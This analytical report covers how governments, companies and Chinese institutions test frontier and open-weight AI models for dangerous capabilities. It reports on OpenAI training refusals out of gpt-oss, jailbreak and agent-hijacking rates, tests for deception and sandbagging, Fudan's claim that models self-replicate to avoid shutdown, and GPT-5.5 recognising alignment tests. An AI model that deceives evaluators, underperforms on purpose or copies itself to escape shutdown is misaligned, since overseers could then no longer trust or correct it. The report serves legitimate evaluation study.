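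Outsiders can test a closed model through the public interface, where they get the version customers use, with refusals and filters on. Under a special agreement, the developer may also switch the filters off, supply a helpful-only version or let testers read the model's reasoning. OpenAI must approve what testers with such agreements publish, as with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has released extracts from these agreements, and one makes an exception for noncommercial research on a version that is already public. Under the same extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

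| | Downloaded weights | Closed model, public interface | Closed model, special access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Only the terms of the licence | An account | An agreement with the developer |
| Who approves publication | Nobody but the tester | Usually nobody but the tester | At OpenAI, the developer |
| Refusals and filters | Testers can remove them | Stay on | Developer may remove them |
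| Who can repeat the test | Anyone with the files and enough computing | Anyone, until the developer changes or withdraws the model | Only people with the same access |

Basic tests of an open-weight model can be cheap. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

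Anyone who repeats a test also needs the original settings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, supplies. CAISI's own figures also vary a little. It reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, and six days later reported 24% jointly with UK AISI.

### What a modified copy can do

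In August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models it was about to release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a proper test of an open-weight model should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company made such changes itself.

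OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI then imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained one copy of the model to search the web and answer biology questions, including those in WMDP and one part of LAB-Bench. It trained another copy for hacking, using 264 competition puzzles. Attackers can train models on public tests in the same way.

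The biology training had its clearest effect on questions the released model refused to answer. Human experts score about 20% on one test of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The trained copy did better than the experts, but the released model scored zero because it refused, so testing only the released version would have shown no ability.

The hacking training achieved little. The original model never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Neither the hacking copy nor o3, the closed OpenAI model used for comparison, completed a simulated network without hints. OpenAI tried several other techniques, and none added more than four percentage points.

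The trained copy of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four SecureBio tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", so both sets of results support its conclusion that an attacker could not bring gpt-oss to that level.

OpenAI also argued that the release would add little danger, because other open-weight models already scored nearly as well on most of the biology tests. It had not given those models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated their abilities, which strengthens the argument. But if every developer reasons this way, they could end up releasing very dangerous models through a series of small steps, none of which looks important by itself. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

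Outside experts reviewed this work but did not repeat the training. OpenAI showed them its methods and test records over several weeks, and it published which of their recommendations it had and had not adopted. OpenAI says it chose a review because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. That is a fair reason, and SecureBio's part in the biology tests provided some outside measurement. But the reviewers could only judge the attack OpenAI had devised, so they couldn't show that a different one would also fail.

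OpenAI tested modified versions of gpt-oss, and outside experts reviewed its method. Because the weights of gpt-oss are public, others can try their own attacks on it. They can't reproduce OpenAI's experiment exactly, because the company described its training only in outline and kept the modified versions private.

### What other open-weight developers publish

Several other developers have released powerful open-weight models without publishing comparable tests. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute searched developers' reports for dangerous-capability tests. It found none for DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3 that covered biology or chemistry, hacking, AI research, scheming or manipulation.

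Z.ai published slightly more about GLM-5. The index credits the company with releasing the same version that went through its final safety tests, but no details of any biology test were found. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, Berkeley's test of reproducing software flaws. The score is evidence of hacking ability, but the Future of Life Institute does not count it as risk assessment, and readers have to work out what it means for safety. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results for the later GLM-5.2 on hacking benchmarks, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

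These companies may have run tests that they did not publish. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, and only Z.ai of the three answered the institute's survey. Outsiders cannot use unpublished tests, so almost all the public evidence on what these models could do if misused comes from outside the companies. For the Chinese models, much of it comes from CAISI and UK AISI. Outsiders may test any open-weight model, but nobody is required to. Mistral Large 3 does not appear in CAISI's announced assessments or among UK AISI's main published results.

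### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI, whose mandate includes assessing foreign AI, published its first report on Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

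The jailbreak and hijacking results matter most to a company building a product on DeepSeek's models, and less to an attacker with the weights, who can remove the refusals instead of looking for a prompt that gets around them. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the weights of the other American models tested are private.

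In December, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7% | 40.0% |

Kimi did better than gpt-oss at exploiting known flaws in web applications and worse on competition puzzles.

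CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate combines nine benchmarks in five subjects: hacking, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gives each model one ability score and each task one difficulty score, chosen to fit the pattern of successes and failures. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task, so

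ratio of odds = 10^(d/400)

where d is the difference between two models' scores. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier.

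Hacking is one of the five equally weighted subjects, so the eight-month figure mostly reflects abilities that are not dangerous in themselves. A single score can also hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on each of the three mathematics tests but 32% on CAISI's hacking puzzles, a figure CAISI estimated from part of the set.

### How far behind on hacking

UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 only on hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, eight of them at expert level. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. The table lists these estimates beside CAISI's.

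| Open-weight model | Tester | Subject | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
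| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months behind the frontier fits GLM-5.2 well. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones, a simulated network, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was itself behind the frontier. The institute considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks.

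UK AISI also reports that the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. The earlier figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't check the change. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a separate, earlier estimate of four to eight months, based on external data. The July study covers only hacking, and AISI warns against using it to draw conclusions about other abilities.

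Open-weight models can be only a few months behind the leading models and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI does not claim to know whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after UK AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could complete it. But in their joint report, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious result on ExploitBench. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes published these findings on 23 July, before the weights were due, which was early enough to inform a decision about releasing them. However,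 they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, so they lacked the usual advantages of testing with open weights. By contrast, CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 a month after that model's release, when nobody could recall the copies.

None of these government tests shows what a determined attacker could get from a modified copy. CAISI did not test versions with refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full ability, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Leaving refusals in place may matter little for hacking tests, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Refusals can hide much more of a model's ability in biology, as the gpt-oss experiment showed.

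### Biology tests by nonprofits and universities

SecureBio's work on gpt-oss also produced results for a Chinese model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the modified versions of gpt-oss scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's four tests than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The tests did not cover Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI ran its own biology tests on all three Chinese models, so some of the public evidence about them comes from a competitor.

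University and nonprofit researchers had tested open-weight models on biology before, notably the WMDP team, which used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the training data to keep such knowledge out, and argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that this builds safeguards that resist tampering. OpenAI's experience suggests that mild filtering isn't enough. The company removed harmful material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. After OpenAI trained away the model's refusals, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not had the same reduction.

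The government reports on the 2026 models don't establish whether GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro can help someone make a pathogen. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did and less often than other Chinese models, but it did not check the answers. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro includes general science questions but no test of weapons-related biology.

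### A government testing a rival's models

The United States has an interest in finding that Chinese models are weak or unsafe, and officials have been open about it. In CAISI's September 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) says the report describes Chinese models as "adversary AI". In the announcement, Lutnick uses the phrase, and it also appears in a list of CAISI's tasks.

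A tester with a stake in the result can influence it through the choice of tests, without misreporting any scores. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. Each chose its own benchmarks, and DeepSeek had an interest in showing a small gap. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would prevent it from dropping those on which DeepSeek did well, but not from initially choosing benchmarks that favoured American models.

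The best reply to this objection is that other people can download the Chinese models and repeat the tests. This works for some of CAISI's findings but not all. Compared with Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell furthest behind on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Who can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 63% | 46% | Those given access by the ARC Prize Foundation |
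| Translating software (PortBench) | 60% | 44% | CAISI, which keeps the test private |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46% | 32% | Anyone, since the test is public |

A sceptic therefore has to trust CAISI on some of the most important results. The tests of the American models can also be harder to repeat, because for its report on GLM-5.2 CAISI used versions without filters, which ordinary customers can't get.

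Some of CAISI's findings favour the Chinese models, which counts against the claim that it is simply biased. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less to use on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but by May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

UK AISI's results partly corroborate CAISI's. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on both UK AISI's short tasks and CAISI's hacking tests. The two institutes used different tasks, so their agreement is good evidence on that point, though Britain is an American ally and the institutes work together. Agreement from a Chinese institution would be more persuasive, and several Chinese institutions test the same models.

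## Chinese institutions' tests of frontier risks

Five Chinese institutions have produced the country's best-known tests of severe AI risks, and four of them have tested both American and Chinese models. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that also trains its own models. Many researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research academy under the industry ministry. Concordia AI is an independent social enterprise, and the fifth institution is Fudan University in Shanghai.

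| Tester | Main tests | Models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 and February 2026 | 18, then 13, Chinese and foreign | Seven risk areas, then five |
| Concordia AI | Regular monitoring, first for the third quarter of 2025 | 47 by July 2026, Chinese and foreign | Hacking, biology, chemistry, loss of control |
| Beijing-AISI | February 2026 | 22, Chinese and foreign | 94 kinds of risk, from hate speech to self-replication |
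| CAICT | Rounds of tests since 2024 | 15 Chinese models in July 2025 | Mainly product security and harmful content |
| Fudan University | December 2024 and March 2025 | 2 systems, then 32 | Self-replication |

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network that includes several of these institutions and acts as a Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its members publish tests under their own names, so a citation should credit the member that did the work.

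### Shanghai AI Laboratory's study of 18 models

Shanghai AI Laboratory published the broadest Chinese study of severe risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in July 2025. The lab tested six models from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek and ten from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. All 18 were already available, so the results could not have delayed their release.

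The lab used a framework it had written with Concordia AI. The framework divides a threat into three parts: the conditions in which people use the model, who or what might cause harm, and what the model would have to be able to do. For example, if a novice wants to grow a pathogen with help from a downloaded model that no company monitors, the novice is the source of the threat, the lack of monitoring is part of the conditions, and the ability that matters is laboratory troubleshooting. The same ability would be less worrying in a service whose operator could spot and block the requests.

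Two kinds of threshold follow from this analysis. A red line is an outcome that the lab considers intolerable. A yellow line is an early warning, tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. A model's position relative to these lines puts it in one of three zones:

- Green: the developer can release the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control the release.
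- Red: the developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

The lab also measured general ability in subjects such as coding and mathematics. It took some of those scores from a public leaderboard and ran other tests itself, partly with UK AISI's Inspect software. It then reached these conclusions about risk:

| Risk area | What the lab tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
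| Hacking | Competition puzzles and autonomous attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Most models may be yellow |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure, deliberately doing badly on tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
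| Uncontrolled AI research | Seeming to share the developer's goals while pursuing others | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone given |

No model crossed a red line. The lab assigned no zone to collusion because that risk depends on more than what a single model can do.

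The biology result is tentative. The lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need a more detailed analysis of the threats to say more. In its summary, it rated the models yellow for hazardous biological knowledge but green for troubleshooting laboratory protocols. OpenAI puts most weight on troubleshooting when it decides whether a model could help a novice. Quoting only the yellow rating could therefore make these models sound more useful for experiments than the lab found them to be.

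In its test on AI research, the Shanghai lab examined whether a model hides its real goals, which most Western testers would call an alignment evaluation. METR's RE-Bench, by contrast, measures whether a model can do the research. The Shanghai result therefore doesn't show that these 18 models were poor AI researchers.

The lab also found that safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion fell gradually with newer models, so the green ratings from 2025 may not apply to later ones.

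Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the Intern family of models, but none of them was among the 18 models in the study. The lab was therefore an outside evaluator, meaning that it had not trained any of the models it tested. It would not be one if it tested an Intern model. The lab was also a developer judging other developers' models, as OpenAI and Anthropic were when they tested each other's models that summer.

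### What the lab added in 2026

In February 2026 the lab published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and two models from ByteDance, but none came from DeepSeek. The others included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The lab updated five of its seven risk areas but did not update biology and chemistry, so its findings on those two subjects still cover only models from July 2025 or earlier.

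To test models' hacking ability, the lab used Stanford's Cybench puzzles and its own PACEbench, which it expanded to 32 simulated environments. On Cybench, the models solved easy and medium puzzles but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex analysis of unfamiliar programs. They also rarely recovered from a mistake.

But by then, Anthropic's best models solved most or all of the Cybench tasks that the company ran. The Shanghai study included only one Claude model, the less capable Sonnet 4.5, and the lab's agent software may also have limited the models' performance. The study's finding is sound evidence about the models it tested with that software, but it doesn't describe the frontier models of February 2026.

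The persuasion tests in version 1.5 measured how far one AI model could shift another's opinions. A training method that the lab devised reduced the shift by up to 62.36%, but this result is about protecting models from manipulation and doesn't show whether the method would protect people. In its work on deception, the lab found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects even if just 1–5% of its training examples were bad. The lab was studying how training can go wrong, so this finding doesn't show that any released model has the fault.

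### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI, which helped write the lab's framework, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Concordia repeats its tests so that readers can follow changes over time. The launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, argues that developers' assessments of their own models lack standardisation and independent verification. The first report covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

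Concordia launched a second version of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An index combines many scores, so its value depends on which tests Concordia includes and how it weights them. If Concordia did not recalculate the older values for the new version, some of the increase could come from changes in the tests or weights. METR's figures for older models, for example, changed when it revised its tasks.

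News reports of the same launch gave broader conclusions. According to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, Concordia had monitored 47 models and saw four new dangers. One was that leading models could find software flaws on their own and might launch attacks. The other three were AI systems improving themselves, agents entering the software of banks, hospitals and factories, and research cycles shrinking from years to days. The last two describe how people use AI, so tests of the 47 models can't establish them.

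Concordia also works with developers. Five people at Concordia and three at Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They argue that developers should set more cautious thresholds for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights or monitor how people use them. The framework is guidance and contains no test results for Z.ai's models. Readers can still use it to judge Z.ai, which had published no hacking or safeguard results for GLM-5.2. If Concordia rates a GLM model favourably, the partnership is a reason to treat that rating with caution.

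Concordia also publishes surveys of Chinese AI safety research, titled *State of AI Safety in China*. A test result quoted from one of these surveys may come from another institution, in which case the citation should name that institution.

### A Beijing ranking that put Claude first

Despite its similar name, Beijing-AISI is not a national body like UK AISI. *ForesightSafety Bench*, by its researchers Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tested 22 models from seven families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen. The test covers ordinary harms such as privacy violations and hate speech, as well as biology, chemistry, loss of control and self-replication. Tong and colleagues released it publicly, so others can repeat at least part of the work.

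In an overall safety ranking of 18 models, Claude models did best, with DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. Nearly all the models did well on ordinary harms and much worse in newer areas such as autonomous action and scientific research. The team also tried five jailbreak methods. Llama models, which had seemed safe when asked directly, gave harmful answers several times as often under attack, and sometimes far more often, while Claude's rate fell in some cases.

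The ranking mostly reflects how models behave. A model can rank as safe because it refuses to discuss pathogens, even if it contains more information about them than any other model. The ranking therefore isn't evidence that Claude is less capable of helping with a weapon.

CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to jailbreak than American ones, but this may not contradict DeepSeek's high position in Beijing-AISI's overall ranking. CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models with a different jailbreak, and the ranking combines 20 groups of risks. Beijing-AISI also placed an American company's models first, which is some evidence against national bias.

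Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures. They take this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule. Their results for Gemini suggest the opposite, since the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted harmful requests better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

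### CAICT's tests for industry

CAICT started its AI safety tests in April 2024 and runs them with an industry alliance, which helps it recruit companies. In the 2026 round, companies register, CAICT tests their models in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the American academic Jeffrey Ding. Since companies choose whether to enter, the results may not represent Chinese models as a whole.

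In July 2025, CAICT published safety results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", the lowest of its four grades, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Because these assessments concerned models that write code, a "high risk" rating from CAICT is not equivalent to "High" in OpenAI's framework.

CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also tested DeepSeek's R1, and found sensitive material in 6% of its reasoning. In another test, a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT didn't name that model and, according to ChinAI, anonymises most of the results it reports. Outsiders can't compare an anonymous result with another laboratory's, and buyers can't use it to avoid the model.

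The 2026 round includes tests of coding models, AI smartphones and agents that automate security work. None of the examples that ChinAI lists tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon. CAICT says in its 2025 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that safety testing is becoming more difficult and that defences are still at an exploratory stage.

### Fudan's self-replication claim

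Of the five institutions, Fudan University's School of Computer Science made the most alarming claim. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that two AI systems, one using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the other Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, could copy themselves. It adds that the systems could use this ability to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of copies. Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) made the same claim about 11 of 32 systems. The ability increased with the models' general capability.

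OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested o3-mini and Gemini on similar tasks and reported minimal risk. Fudan's test may have been easier, although the researchers say they followed the companies' own evaluation protocol. The second study's larger sample also makes a fluke less likely. But this doesn't explain why Llama and Qwen models, which the researchers call weaker, succeeded where the companies' models apparently could not. The software around the model may account for some of the difference, because a model can't copy anything without tools for running commands and finding files. If so, Fudan's result applies to particular combinations of model and software.

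The definition of self-replication matters even more. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B are open-weight models, so copying them requires no theft. A closed model would first have to extract its weights from its developer's systems. It would then have to keep the copy running, which models struggled to do in UK AISI's RepliBench tests. A system that can copy itself in a laboratory may therefore still be unable to spread on the internet.

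Shanghai AI Laboratory's study is more directly comparable, because its 18 models included the same Llama and Qwen models. The lab tested whether a model could install a working copy of itself on other machines, and concluded that no model had crossed its red line. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since Fudan treated successful copying as the red line, while Shanghai reserved the term for an intolerable outcome.

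Fudan researchers reported in March 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves in a controlled test. They described the findings as giving the world time to agree on controls, which is more measured than saying that AI has already escaped human control.

### What Chinese rules require

No binding national standard in China requires developers to test for frontier risks such as help with weapons or loss of control. Companies that offer generative AI to the public generally have to assess the service and file it with the authorities, but the required tests mainly cover prohibited content. A completed filing is not evidence that a model cannot help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

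Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped shape Chinese AI policy, said in an interview that ChinAI summarises that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model misbehave. She said the system relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government.

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published official recommendations in its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as a toolbox rather than a new law. Version 2.0 followed a year later and covered catastrophic risks in more detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reports that it warned of losing control over knowledge about nuclear,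 biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 also recommended keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data.

TC260 replaced that version with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website, says research institutes and companies helped write the new version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) describes version 3.0's measures as recommendations. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, says that version 3.0 has five grades of risk and discusses models that deceived their testers or refused to shut down.

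These documents are easy to confuse with Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which has also reached version 2.0. TC260's framework is official guidance on AI safety in general, while the Frontier framework is the two institutions' own proposal for managing severe risks.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on version 3.0 of the framework, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three intended layers of testing: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, acknowledges in the same report that China urgently needs more routine professional testing. He mentions contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, but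 not tests of whether a model can help make weapons.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were better prepared in laws and institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and staff from CAICT and several Chinese developers contributed. They recommend testing models for dangerous abilities before release, against thresholds set in advance, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also want countries to coordinate their tests so that others can compare and review the results.

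## How independent the outside testers are

Outside testers depend on developers to different degrees. A reader can judge how much by grading a test on access, time, money and control over publication.

| | Weak | Fair | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the public product | Queries to an unreleased model | Further training of the model, or a view of its internal workings |
| Time | Under 10 business days | 10 to 19 business days | 20 business days or more |
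| Money | Developer pays on undisclosed terms | Developer pays on disclosed terms that don't depend on the result | No payment, except free use of the model |
| Publication | Developer writes the only public account | Tester publishes after the developer's review | Tester publishes without approval |

The 20-day threshold comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the 10-day threshold is half of that. Averaging the four grades would be a mistake, because a tester who has no time to use generous access gains little from it.

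### Access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three depths of access to a model:

- Black-box: the tester sends queries and reads the answers. Access is still black-box if the developer removes the model's refusals, switches off the filters or shows the model's reasoning.
- Grey-box: the tester can also train the model on its own data, or see some internal signals, such as how probable the model considered each possible next word.
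- White-box: the tester can view and change the model's internal workings, and can examine the safety filters separately from the model.

Testers with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. A tester who can only query the model may never find the prompt that reveals the ability, while one who can train the model for the task gets a more reliable upper limit on what it can do. Deeper access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. A grey-box tester might work out a model's size and design, and a tester who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements can contain most of these risks. As far as they know, no outside tester has yet had white-box access to a closed model.

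Testers also need four kinds of information, according to the taxonomy: the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. What a developer discloses about its own results can range from only confirming whether they conflict with the tester's, as OpenAI once did for METR, to sharing full reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues combine these scales into three access levels. Level 1 is black-box access with limited information. Level 2 adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the developer's test methods, and Level 3 adds white-box access and full internal reports. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 1 the minimum under the EU code, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. Every level gives testers at least 20 business days, and most tests with published dates fall short of Level 1 because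 they were shorter than that.

The Future of Life Institute asked developers what access they gave outside testers for its July 2026 index. OpenAI said it had provided a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5.5, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, and Meta said it had done the same with Muse Spark. Google DeepMind said it had switched off the filters on Gemini 3.1 Pro that were relevant to each tester's subject. All of this is black-box access, meaning testers could query the models but not inspect their internals. The three companies also capped the number of queries, but at a higher level than for ordinary customers.

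Even with black-box access, an evaluator's conclusion can depend on whether they can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly. But OpenAI had also let Apollo read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples Apollo found clear signs that the model had identified the task as a possible alignment test. This gave Apollo a reason to doubt the reassuring result, which an evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed.

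OpenAI also advises testers on how to draw out a model's full ability, and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own agent software. The request is reasonable, because weak agent software can make a capable model look harmless. But it also gives the developer influence over part of the method, so a report should state which software the tester used and who recommended it.

### Time

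The EU code calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Few documented tests come close:

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | A week or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
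| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | Four business days |

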